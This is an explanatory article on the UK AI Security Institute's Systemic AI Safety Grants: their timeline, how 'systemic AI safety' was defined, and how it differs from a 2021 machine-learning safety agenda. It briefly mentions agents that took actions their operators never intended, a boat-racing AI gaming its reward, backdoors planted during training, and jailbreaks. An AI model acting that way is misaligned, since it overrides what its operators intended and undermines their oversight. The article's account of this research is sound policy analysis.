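# The UK AI Safety Institute's Systemic AI Safety Grants and the Idea of Societal Resilience

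## The institute and the timeline of the grants programme

The Systemic AI Safety Grants programme is a UK government fund for research on how society can withstand the risks from the spread of artificial intelligence (AI). The AI Safety Institute, a research body then part of the government's science and technology department, ran the programme with the national research funders. Ministers announced the money in May 2024 and invited applications that October, and the institute chose 20 projects. Before the programme, the institute had worked mainly on AI models themselves, testing what they could do and how people might misuse them. With the grants, it turned to the use of those models in hospitals, financial markets and energy grids.

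### The institute

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), traces the institute to a taskforce with a £100 million fund, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in spring 2023. The fund was first meant to give the country its own AI capabilities and spread the use of reliable models. Within months Sunak had turned the taskforce towards safety and put Ian Hogarth in charge, a technology investor who had recently signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Sunak announced a permanent institute on 26 October 2023, a date his technology secretary confirmed to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute opened on 2 November, as the first international AI Safety Summit closed at Bletchley Park. No other state had such a body at the time.

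By then the taskforce had taken the name "Frontier AI Taskforce", and the institute has used the word "frontier" throughout its work since. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023) reproduces the definition used at the summit, which covers models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The definition has no fixed threshold, so the set of models it covers changes as new ones are released. Ministers conceded that the term was contested. They also gave the institute a somewhat wider remit than the term suggests, including narrow systems, built for one task, where the potential for harm is high.

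Companies expected to release powerful new models in 2024, and the institute's first job was to set up the means of testing them before launch, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The founding policy paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), added basic research on AI safety and the exchange of information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Ministers gave the institute no regulatory powers. It does not certify models as safe, has no say over their release, and relies on developers for access to unreleased models.

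The policy paper also allowed for work like the later grants. It listed four areas for early evaluations: capabilities that could help criminals or hostile states, the effects of AI on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and the possibility that people lose control of a system. For the second area, it proposed "sociotechnical" evaluations, which treat people, organisations and technology as one system, to measure the diffuse effects of building AI into daily life. It also stated that evaluations alone would not make the use of advanced AI safe. But when the government first described the grants in May 2024, it acknowledged that the institute had so far focused on how models themselves could be misused or do accidental harm.

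The institute published its first test results that same month, as the programme began. Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* reported that several of the five unnamed language models tested had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, but none could carry out longer, more complex tasks without a human overseeing the work. All five remained highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Most of the improvement in frontier models' ability to work alone came after the institute wrote its call for proposals. By September 2026, according to the AI minister's statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), frontier models could increasingly complete long and complex tasks with little or no human involvement once somebody had set the task. He cited the institute's finding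 that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, with the newest models well ahead of that trend.

The growth of AI agents shows the same gap. AI agents carry out multi-step tasks on digital platforms with limited supervision. In October 2024 the institute's staff wrote of agents mostly as a prospect, asking how models, "potentially operating as agents", might interact outside the laboratory and what risks could follow (AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*). Two years later Narayan reported incidents from the summer of 2026 in which agents, left to work alone for hours or days, had taken consequential actions that their operators never intended. The institute was among the organisations that disclosed such incidents. In October 2026 the government began planning its response to a major incident involving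 agents, which officials think could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies they are used to (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and help with chemical or biological weapons. The institute stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke the department up. Responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*,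 2026). *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) places it more specifically under a new unit at Number 10 that serves the prime minister and cabinet. The first grant round, from announcement to selection, took place while the institute was part of DSIT.

### The announcement in Seoul

Britain and South Korea hosted the second international summit on AI in Seoul in May 2024. On its second day, 22 May, Michelle Donelan, Sunak's technology secretary, announced up to £8.5 million in research grants. She said that systems for evaluating models were now in place and that "Phase 2" of the plan had to be about "making AI safe across the whole of society" (UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*). Researchers would study how to protect the public from risks such as deepfakes and cyber-attacks, and how to obtain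 benefits such as higher productivity. The strongest proposals could receive further money and grow into longer projects.

Shahar Avin and Christopher Summerfield were to lead the work. Avin, a senior research associate at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge who had earlier worked at Google, came on secondment to run the programme. Summerfield was already the institute's research director, and the institute still listed him in that post in 2026. He said the programme should produce "a huge body of ideas" about adapting infrastructure to a world with AI embedded in everything. That was probably the right expectation for a first round, because the institute was looking for promising lines of work in a field with few established ones.

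Donelan named two partners, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Alan Turing Institute. UKRI is the public body that distributes most of the government's research money, through research councils and an innovation agency. The Alan Turing Institute is the national institute for data science and AI. Ottoline Leyser, UKRI's chief executive, and Helen Margetts, the Turing's director of public policy, both welcomed the programme on the day. The AI Safety Institute also hoped to work with its counterparts abroad, although applicants had to be based in the UK.

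*Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), a short guidance page from the UK government, was published before applications opened. It gave an expected number of about 20 exploratory or proof-of-concept grants and promised application papers "in due course". Researchers from any field were invited to take part, provided that a university, business, civil society organisation or public body could receive the funds on their behalf. The government gave urgency as its reason for starting, since it wanted a research programme under way before developers built and released more advanced models. Researchers nevertheless waited almost five months for applications to open.

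### The change of government and the October call

During those five months, Sunak lost the July 2024 election to Keir Starmer's Labour Party, whose manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Peter Kyle became technology secretary. In opposition, he had attacked Sunak after the Bletchley summit for asking too little of those companies. Kyle kept the programme, its subject and its total budget, although new ministers often drop or rename what their predecessors have only announced.

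He opened the first phase on 15 October 2024. It was worth £4 million, and the institute was looking to back around 20 projects with up to £200,000 each, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. That left £4.5 million of Donelan's £8.5 million for later phases. These were 12-month seed grants, small awards to explore an idea or prove that it can work. The call text, which the Cambridge data science centre C2D3 passed on to its researchers in *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, offered the prospect of "more substantial awards" in future rounds. The institute later gave its own funding as £66 million per financial year, so the first phase was equal to about 6% of one year's budget at that rate.

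The AI Safety Institute's official listing, *Systemic Safety Grants*, set a quick timetable. Applications closed on 26 November, six weeks after opening. Reviewers were to report on a first sift by mid-December, and an expert panel was to meet in early January. The grants were to begin on 5 February 2025, ten weeks after the deadline. The listing gives mid-January as the date for final results, but Kyle's announcement gives the end of the month, which would have left successful teams only days before starting work.

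Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* treated the October launch as a continuation of Donelan's announcement, with more detail on aims and timing. That is correct about the money, but the argument for spending it had changed. Kyle's stated focus was "speeding up the adoption of AI across the country" to boost growth and improve public services, and he wanted the grants because people would not accept AI in those services unless they trusted it. Donelan had also spoken of benefits, but as one of the things researchers might study. For Kyle they were the main reason to fund safety research. He also added a risk absent from the Seoul announcement, that AI systems might fail unexpectedly, for instance in finance. The risks listed until then had mostly involved deliberate misuse.

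The partners also changed. UKRI remained involved throughout, but the partners named in October were two of its parts: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds university research in engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences, and Innovate UK, which supports innovation in business. The Alan Turing Institute no longer appeared as a partner in Kyle's announcement or the official listing, and the government gave no reason in either. The most likely explanation is that by October the institute needed help running a competition. EPSRC and Innovate UK run funding competitions routinely, while the Turing is itself a research organisation. EPSRC's existing eligibility rules also gave the institute a test for university applicants, though the call was open to companies and civil society groups too.

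Such help mattered because, as the institute later reported on its grants page, this was the first grant scheme it had delivered. It also reported that it had selected 20 projects, the number estimated in May 2024, and that they were under way. By then it had been renamed the AI Security Institute. Kyle had announced the new name in Munich nine days after the grants were due to start, so the successful teams had applied to the AI Safety Institute but did nearly all their work under the new name. He said that the change would not alter the institute's work (UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*).

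### The word "systemic"

In the UK programme, "systemic" refers to the institutions, services and infrastructure in which people use an AI model. The word has other meanings in finance, European law and machine-learning research. In finance, a systemic risk is the danger that one failure spreads until it threatens the whole system. A few of the problems in the institute's call are of that type, but most are not. Ritchie and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act has a category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which lawmakers first defined as those trained using more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A model can meet that test before anyone uses it, whereas the UK programme is concerned with what happens once people do. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks and three co-authors used "systemic safety" for research that applies machine learning to hazards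 in the surroundings of AI systems, such as weak cyber defences.

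## How the institute defined systemic AI safety

In 2024 the institute defined systemic AI safety in four texts, each with different wording. The first was the guidance page that the UK government published on the day of Donelan's announcement in Seoul. The other three accompanied the October call for proposals: a blog post, a set of frequently asked questions (FAQ) for applicants, and a list of sample projects (the AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*).

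### The wording

The programme's FAQ has the shortest definition of systemic AI safety, which it describes as an attempt to protect societies, and the "key infrastructure within them", against dangers that AI deployment brings now or may bring later. Deployment means using a model in a product, service or workplace, as distinct from building it. In the blog post, the AI Security Institute called systemic AI safety a field that aims to understand and reduce the broader societal risks of deployment, "beyond the capabilities of individual models". The May guidance includes the premise that the danger from AI depends on the systems and infrastructure around a model as well as on the model, but it doesn't really define the term.

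| Text | Thing to protect | Source of the hazard | Point of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance, May 2024 | People and society | AI models and the systems in which they operate | An unspecified "systems-focused approach" |
| Blog post, October 2024 | Societal systems, including critical infrastructure | Deployment of frontier AI, within sectors and across society | Measures beyond the models |
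| FAQ for applicants | Societies and their key infrastructure | Deployment and implementation of AI | Societal systems, in contrast to models |
| List of examples | Societal infrastructure and systems | Wider use of AI and more capable models | Anything except the model |

The definitions share a fairly clear core, in which researchers intervene outside the model to protect a societal system or a piece of infrastructure from hazards that come from people deploying AI. The October texts also share a horizon of two to five years, which the May guidance lacked.

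The blog post is unclear about whether systemic safety involves changing models or preparing society for them. A list of priority research areas directly follows the definition and includes evaluations of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards, which would make the institute's existing model tests part of systemic safety. The next sentence, about "now expanding our focus" to systemic impact, suggests that the list was meant to describe work the institute was already doing. The FAQ more clearly distinguishes model safety, which means making the models safer, for example by testing them for harmful capabilities, from systemic safety, which means preparing society for the models that arrive.

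### The model-or-system test

The institute used the example of AI-generated misinformation to show applicants what the call covered. It excluded research on fine-tuning a model (training it further on selected material) to make its outputs more factual. It welcomed applicants who assumed that AI outputs would often be unreliable and wanted to study how to build users' trust in legitimate digital content. In May the UK government had given the similar example of curbing fake images by acting on the platforms that spread them instead of the models that generate them.

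These projects also address somewhat different harms. Fine-tuning mainly reduces unintended errors in one developer's model. It does nothing about other developers' models or people who deliberately make fakes. A reliable way to recognise genuine news photographs would help against deliberate fakes, whether they were made with any developer's model or without AI. It would do much less for a student who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot, a part of the misinformation problem that the call left to others.

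The blog post makes the same distinction for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. With a power grid, for example, measuring whether a model can find a flaw in a substation's software is model safety, and so is training the model to refuse the request. Finding out whether the grid operator would notice an intruder, or how quickly it could restore supply, is systemic safety. The institute also wanted researchers to use frontier AI defensively, for instance in tools that detect threats automatically. Building such a tool involves work on a model, perhaps including training, but it still counts as systemic safety because the tool makes the grid safer. This part of the programme is close to what the 2021 paper called systemic safety.

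An identifier for an AI agent is harder to classify. It is a label that lets other parties recognise which agent they are dealing with, so that a bank or a website could trace the agent's actions after something goes wrong. The label does not change the model's abilities, and it is useless unless banks, websites and investigators read it, but it looks like a change to the AI product because the agent's provider has to attach it. The AI Security Institute listed identifiers as in scope, together with real-time monitoring and activity logs, under the heading of infrastructure for agents. It also asked there which new threats from agents could not be addressed by any measure before deployment.

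DNA synthesis presents the reverse difficulty. Specialist companies make DNA to order, and screening means checking each sequence for dangerous genetic material before making it. This happens far from any chatbot, so the point of intervention clearly fits the institute's definition. It is less clear that the source of the hazard does, since a person could order a dangerous sequence without help from AI. The institute still listed AI tools for screening among its examples, along with studies of how advances in biology shift the balance between attack and defence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also count screening as protection against AI-enabled biological attacks in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the expert assessment that governments initiated at Bletchley. They add that their examples of protective measures draw on precedents that did not involve AI.

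Across these cases, the point of intervention is the only criterion that excludes many projects, because almost any social harm can have some link to AI deployment and almost any institution is a societal system.

### The research behind the definition

The institute's list of examples credits earlier work in safety engineering and sociotechnical research on AI, and the blog post also cites a source on how societies adapt.

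For the first, the institute cited a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023). They argue that testing a model cannot establish whether it is safe, because context determines whether a capability causes harm. They therefore propose evaluating at three layers, and they too use misinformation as their example. At the capability layer, an evaluator measures how often a model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, the evaluator examines whether people believe those statements, which depends on who is using the system, for what purpose, and whether the product labels synthetic content. At the systemic impact layer, the evaluator looks for damage to public knowledge or to trust in shared media, which depends partly on whether a society has institutions that check facts. Some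 effects show up only at this last layer. If millions of people write with the same model, their work may grow more alike, which studying one user would not reveal.

Weidinger and her co-authors then collected every evaluation of a generative AI system known to them and their reviewers by 10 October 2023. In the breakdown published by Google DeepMind (2023), 85.6% tested capabilities, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. The collection was not exhaustive, but the imbalance is too large for a few missed studies to explain. Weidinger and her co-authors thought that developers should test capabilities, while governments and other outside parties were often best placed to study systemic impact, since they hold public data and have a long-term duty to keep the public safe. This fairly describes the gap the institute wanted to fill, although the paper deals only with measurement and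 the institute's grants were also meant to pay for remedies.

The engineering source is *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), in which Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applies seven of Nancy Leveson's lessons to AI. Leveson is an engineer who studied accidents in software-controlled systems such as aircraft. The central idea is that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators, managers and rules, and cannot be judged by inspecting one component. High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. After a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, American investigators found that the car's vision system was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path and could not do so. They also found that the design let the driver disengage for long periods and rely too much on the automation, a problem that a better camera would not have fixed.

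Dobbe also says that anyone controlling a hazardous process needs a goal that includes safety constraints, the power to act, a way to observe the state of the process, and an adequate model of how it works. He applies this to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The authorities had the power to act, but they relied on illegitimate inputs, lacked a model of how a false accusation affects a household, and had no constraint to prevent one. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. Dobbe proposes including the effect of errors on families in the analysis from the start, which would have led to proper routes of appeal. A more accurate classifier would have accused fewer innocent people, but it would not have given those still wrongly accused a way to contest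 the decision.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the third source, appeared in the same month as the Seoul announcement. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. Its framework begins with a causal chain of five stages, and each type of intervention acts just before one of them. The table applies the framework to the power grid.

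| Stage | In an attack on a power grid | Intervention just before this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that can find software flaws | Development: leave out the capability, or make the model refuse |
| Diffusion | The model becomes available to a terrorist group | Diffusion: release in stages, or cut off abusive customers |
| Use | The group turns it on the grid's control systems | Avoidance: agreements to prosecute attackers, better detection of intruders |
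| Initial harm | The grid goes down | Defence: AI tools that find and patch flaws, shared warnings between operators |
| Impact | Deaths, economic loss, a threat to national security | Remedy: backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid, compensation |

The first two interventions modify capabilities, and the other three are forms of adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues compare this to climate policy, where cutting emissions is one task and preparing for a hotter climate is another. They give several reasons for not relying on the first two. Training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper, so governments would eventually have to police very small developers. In 2020 the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Users can also strip out safeguards cheaply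 once they have a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Finally, restrictions block legitimate uses. A model that refuses to discuss virology may hinder a bioterrorist, but it hinders students and researchers too.

This table already contains most of the institute's distinction between model and system, in a more precise form, but borderline cases remain. Designing a model so that people can identify its outputs counts as a development intervention, while using provenance data to verify a photograph counts as defence. Similarly, attaching an identifier to an agent would be a development intervention by the provider, and reading it would be defence by a bank. Bernardi and colleagues also list identifiers as a source of information about how people are using AI, which a society needs before it can choose any intervention.

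### Resilience and the argument for adoption

The stated purpose of the grants was resilience. The AI Safety Institute invited proposals on "societal preparedness and resilience to AI risks", and the word recurs in the other texts, but none of the four defines it. Bernardi and colleagues define a resilient society as one with the capacity to keep adapting. They describe adaptation as a continuing cycle of assessing the risks, identifying and evaluating possible responses, putting the chosen ones into practice, and measuring whether they work. On that definition, a country with well-defended power stations could still have poor resilience if nobody there was watching for new kinds of attack.

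Bengio and colleagues use a broader definition that includes defences already in place. They say a resilient society can resist a shock, absorb it without losing its main functions, recover afterwards and adapt so that the next one does less damage. In a cyberattack, a second login check might provide resistance, a divided network could absorb the attack by keeping an infection from spreading, offline backups could allow recovery, and a duty to report incidents could help others learn and adapt. Such measures depend on each other across sectors. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed disrupted because staff could not get to work by road or rail. A project that studied only one sector could easily miss such a dependence.

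The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes a tension within the concept between coping with a shock, which preserves a system as it was, and adapting, which may turn it into something else. When students use chatbots, for example, a university can cope by bringing back handwritten exams or adapt by changing what it teaches and assesses. The institute's wording covers both. Because its first funding round was broad, the institute had little need to choose between them.

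The economic case for public money is reasonably strong. Bengio and colleagues point out that the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that no single organisation has much reason to pay for them, and that AI developers bear only part of the cost of the harm their systems may cause. The evidence that particular measures work is much weaker. For most measures, they found little or no concrete evidence in an AI setting, which is a reason both to make small exploratory grants and to expect modest results from them.

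Ministers gave different reasons for the spending. Donelan presented it as the next stage of a safety policy, while Kyle presented it as a way to win the public trust needed for AI adoption. The institute made Kyle's argument too, in a blog post that repeats the passage on public confidence from the UK government's October announcement almost word for word.

Kyle's argument is weak in its step from research to trust. Research that finds a serious fault in a hospital's AI system should lower confidence in the system, at least until someone repairs the fault. Confidence can also rise for reasons unrelated to safety, such as good advertising. The institute is more careful in its list of examples, where it treats both too much and too little reliance on AI as problems and asks how much is acceptable for a given task.

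Bernardi and colleagues offer a better argument for the same policy, one that does not depend on public opinion. A society that can limit the damage from misuse can leave useful capabilities available that it would otherwise have to restrict. The call, which C2D3 circulated, is compatible with this argument, since it aimed to make the world more resilient to AI-related risks "and to enable its benefits". In 2025, with the projects under way, the AI Security Institute described the programme as increasing resilience so that society could fully realise those benefits.

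### Objections to the definition

One objection is that the definition excludes very little. The FAQ describes the scope as "deliberately broad", and it covers the economy, critical infrastructure, education, the media, law and health. The scope was supposed to be restricted to frontier AI, but the institute's own examples of possible subjects went beyond that to include traffic prediction and road maintenance. Much existing research on technology and society would have qualified without substantive changes.

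The institute limited its broad definition of systemic AI safety by type of work, not by subject. The call excluded work on model safety, which ruled out much of what AI safety researchers were then doing, since most evaluation of generative AI in 2023 dealt with model capabilities. Its time horizon also excluded projects on highly advanced systems that might be decades away. The breadth was deliberate. The institute wanted to hear from groups it had overlooked, and one of its main criteria of success for the first phase was that grant holders should arrive at a shared understanding of systemic AI safety, so it would have been odd to fix that understanding in advance. A definition this broad is defensible for a first round of small grants. It would be much harder to defend for a second round, because it gives no basis for deciding whether a study of courtroom evidence matters more than one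 of water supply.

Another objection is about independence. The institute funded research into whether AI adoption was safe while it was part of DSIT, whose minister wanted faster adoption. This matters even if everyone acts in good faith because, as Weidinger and her co-authors argue, evaluation is never neutral. Somebody has to decide which harms to measure and what counts as safe enough. Dobbe, drawing on accident research, warns that safety defences tend to decay when pressure for cost-effectiveness dominates. A government counting on AI for productivity is under that kind of pressure.

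In the institute's defence, a government that plans to put AI into hospitals has a strong interest in learning about failures early, since it will take the blame for them. The rules also gave some protection, as reviewers from outside the institute and UKRI assessed applications at the first stage. Grant holders owned their results and had to make every reasonable effort to share them with the public, which makes it hard to suppress an unwelcome finding. But the institute made the final selection, in line with the programme's objectives, so the choice of questions could still be biased. The more likely distortion is that nobody gets funded to ask whether a public service should use frontier AI at all.

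Dobbe considers that question unavoidable. On 5 February 2025, the day the grants were due to start, he published *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a reply to the first International AI Safety Report, which had appeared the week before. He complains that the report's experts defined safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs, and so confused it with the reliability of a model. Accurate facial recognition is reliable but dangerous in malicious hands. Weather forecasts in aviation are often wrong, but flying is safe because pilots have real-time measurements and training for sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that people can design safety into systems but never into models alone, and that for many safety-critical uses the logical choice may be to avoid general-purpose AI altogether.

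The institute had cited Dobbe's earlier chapter and accepted much of its reasoning, so the charge applies less to the grants than to the rest of its work, but it still partly applies. Dobbe wants technical and social measures designed together and objects to adding social measures to a technical core, whereas the call separated the two. If a hospital wanted to retrain a diagnostic model and redesign how doctors check its advice in the same project, Dobbe would probably regard that as one piece of safety engineering. Under the call, the redesign was in scope and the retraining was doubtful. The institute could answer that it was only dividing the work between its own model testers and outside researchers, and the FAQ does describe the two sides as interconnected. The 2026 edition of the international report partly answers Dobbe's complaint with a full section on resilience, but Bengio and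 colleagues still present resilience as an extra layer of defence for when technical safeguards fail.

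## How the 2021 academic definition differs

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda first posted in September 2021, described a related but different kind of work more than two and a half years before ministers announced the UK programme. Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google Brain and John Schulman of OpenAI wrote the agenda, and later named this work "systemic safety". "ML" stands for machine learning, the methods by which computer systems, including all frontier AI models, learn from data.

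The 2021 paper was written for academics. In a follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and his co-author explained that much of that audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently cuts short its potential. The follow-up covers many of the same problems but makes existential risk the main concern, so it helps show what at least one of the paper's four authors wanted from the research.

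### The four problems

The paper divides machine-learning safety into four problems, three of which concern the system itself. One of these is robustness, the ability to withstand unusual events and deliberate attacks. For example, a self-driving car may never have encountered an ambulance in front of a green light, and an attacker can alter an image so slightly that a person sees no change but a classifier confidently misclassifies it.

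Monitoring means inspecting models for hazards. One hazard is a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an attacker plants during training. A face-recognition system with a backdoor might work normally for months and then unlock a door for anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses. Monitoring also covers abilities that developers did not expect. For example, larger versions of GPT-3 could do arithmetic even though OpenAI had not explicitly trained them to.

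Alignment is the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals people actually have. In a boat-racing game, an AI player earned a high score without finishing the race, while going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. Its designers had rewarded it for points as a stand-in for winning.

The fourth problem, systemic safety, lies in a system's surroundings. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" explains how it relates to the other problems with the example of a wet floor. The paper treats risk as the product of how common a hazard is, how much people are exposed to it and how badly it hurts them. A fan that dries the floor faster reduces the hazard, as systemic safety does. Warning signs reduce exposure, as monitoring does. Robustness corresponds to young adults being hurt less by a fall than elderly people are.

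In this scheme, the "resilience" the UK institute wanted is closest to robustness, because both mean suffering less from a given hazard. But the 2021 paper applies robustness to machine-learning systems, while the institute wanted society to be robust.

### From "external" to "systemic"

In the 2021 versions of the paper, the section on the fourth problem is headed "External Safety". A 2022 revision changed the heading to "Systemic Safety". The early versions use the word "systemic" only in passing, for instance in a statement that systemic safety issues can make a technology unsafe.

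The old name suits the contents better. The 2021 abstract described the problem as one of risks to how people handle machine-learning systems, which centres on those systems and treats everything else as external. The revised abstract refers to "reducing systemic hazards", which could describe almost any danger to society, including most of those in the UK call. The new name therefore makes the academic idea look more like the UK one than it is.

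Under the 2021 definition, external safety research "applies ML to mitigate potential contextual hazards" that could decisively cause machine-learning systems to fail or be misdirected. A contextual hazard is a danger in a system's surroundings, such as an insecure computer network or a government making decisions in a panic. To qualify, research must use machine learning as a tool and address a hazard that matters because of what it could do to a machine-learning system or to the way people use one.

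The paper uses nuclear weapons to show why a technology's surroundings matter. It describes them as a dependable technology that became especially unsafe during the Cold War, when misunderstanding and political turbulence led to several close calls. Better engineering of the warheads would not have removed that danger. The paper argues that a reliable AI system is likewise not safe if the institutions in charge of it make bad decisions.

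### Cyberdefence and better decisions

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* develops two research directions. The first is machine learning for cybersecurity, for which it gives two reasons. One is that machine-learning systems run alongside ordinary software, so an intruder who exploits a flaw in that software may gain control of an AI system that has no flaw itself. Developers also need secure computers for any model that is too dangerous to spread. The other reason is that machine learning may strengthen attackers. Hacking took specialist skill in 2021, but a model fine-tuned for the purpose could make it possible for many more people. The paper called the severity of this threat speculative, but the institute's later measurements of how quickly models' cyber abilities were growing have made it much less so.

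"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" suggests that researchers train models to spot intruders, notice when a program sends data it should not, and predict the next phase of an attack. Researchers could judge such warnings by how early they come, how many are correct, how many attacks they miss and how well they explain the danger. Future systems might also write patches for security holes.

All of this work should be clearly defensive. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) therefore includes threat detectors but excludes automated penetration testers, which probe a network for a way in. Software that searches code for flaws is harder to classify because attackers and defenders can both use the results, but the 2021 paper includes it.

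The other direction, which the paper presents as more speculative, is improving the judgement of political leaders and military commanders. The paper proposes machine-learning systems that forecast geopolitical events, epidemics and industrial developments over the following months or years. Researchers could test such a system by giving it only the data available before a pivotal historical event and checking whether it predicts what happened. The paper also proposes advisory systems that raise "crucial considerations", meaning questions or facts that could change a decision. During a crisis, such a system might identify similar past cases, report how often they ended badly, and suggest options that nobody had thought of.

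The authors also warned that leaders might rely too heavily on an accurate forecasting tool, or take bigger risks because they had one. Hendrycks and his co-author later listed objections that they did not necessarily share. One, from the writer Nassim Taleb, is that relying on forecasts gives people a false sense of security and leaves them more exposed to rare disasters. Another is that testing a system on rare events would take decades of historical data. The two authors also warned that work on prediction could speed up AI in general, and said researchers should stop doing it if so.

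An appendix to the paper rates each problem from one to three for importance, neglect and tractability (how much progress research could make). Cybersecurity scores two for importance and three for both neglect and tractability, while decision-making scores two on all three. By these ratings, cybersecurity was the better place for a new researcher to start.

### The two definitions compared

| | Systemic safety in the 2021 paper | Systemic AI safety in the UK programme |
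|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The safe handling of machine-learning systems, and so the people they could harm | Societies and their key infrastructure |
| Direction of harm | From the surroundings to the machine-learning system, and from there to people | From the deployment of AI to society |
| Tools | Machine learning | Anything outside the model, with or without AI |
| Who does the work | Technical machine-learning researchers | Researchers in any field, including those in companies and civil society |
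| Time horizon | None set; both near and distant risks | Two to five years |

The most important difference is the direction of harm. Even where the 2021 paper lists "institutional and societal risks", the phrase refers to risks to institutions that decisively affect machine-learning systems. A defence ministry that commands autonomous weapons clearly counts, and a regulator probably does too. A school whose pupils use chatbots has no such influence over AI, so damage to the school falls largely outside the category, although such a school was a central case for the UK institute.

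The restriction to machine learning as a tool is less of a disagreement than it appears. The four authors admit that "techno-solutionism", the habit of treating social problems as technical ones, has limits. They say they concentrate on machine-learning research because they expect most of their readers to be technical researchers in that field. This is a sensible way to choose what to tell those readers, but it would be an odd boundary for a whole field, because a laboratory could reduce the same hazard by hiring better security staff as by buying an AI intrusion detector. The UK government invited researchers from any field, so it could hardly have asked them all to build machine-learning tools.

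The paper's appendix marks both directions as reducing near-term risks as well as mid- to long-term ones. In the follow-up, Hendrycks and his co-author describe systemic safety as the use of AI to further the goals of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism, the view that the distant future deserves great moral weight. No UK text gives a reason of that kind for the grants. The examples on the AI Security Institute's website are instead developments that applicants could expect soon, such as AI models that act on a user's behalf, adapt to a user's beliefs and increasingly deal with one another.

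### Five invented projects

The table uses five imaginary proposals to show how the differences would affect an applicant. The middle column gives the likely answer under the UK call. The right-hand column applies only to the 2021 paper's section on systemic safety, because a project outside that section may still belong to one of the paper's other three problems.

| Project | UK call | 2021 systemic safety |
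|---|---|---|
| A machine-learning tool that patches the software of a power grid | In | In |
| A machine-learning forecasting aid for ministers | In if it forecasts risks from AI; otherwise doubtful | In |
| A study of how far hospitals rely on AI | In | Out |
| A method of pricing insurance against AI failures | In | Out in most forms |
| Training a model to be more factual | Out | Out |

The grid tool qualifies under both definitions, but small changes could make it fit only one. A version without machine learning would fail the 2021 test but could still win a UK grant if it addressed a threat from AI. A version that protected the computers on which a company stores an unreleased model would fit the 2021 paper's definition very well. The UK institute might have hesitated to fund that version, because the beneficiary would be an AI developer and the link to a societal system would be less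 direct.

Whether the forecasting aid meets the UK definition depends on what it forecasts. Under the 2021 definition, a tool that helped ministers foresee a war would count, because a government in a crisis might use AI weapons rashly. In its FAQ, the UK programme asks for ways to anticipate how people will use and misuse AI, so a tool that predicted AI-enabled fraud would easily meet the UK definition. A general tool for predicting wars would meet it only if the applicants could show that AI deployment was part of the threat. They might have had more success with a study of whether ministers trusted such tools too much.

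The hospital study is close to an example in the UK call, which asks how to classify and monitor reliance on AI for legal and medical information. According to the AI Security Institute, public bodies lacked data on how much people were using AI for such advice, and had no standard measure of how much reliance was appropriate. A researcher could gather that data through interviews and hospital records. The 2021 paper did cover "operational risks", which arise when an organisation cannot run a machine-learning system safely, but its remedies mostly involve changing or inspecting the model. For instance, researchers would check whether a diagnostic system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that doctors know when to doubt it. That check is useful, but it would not show whether a ward could still function if the system went down.

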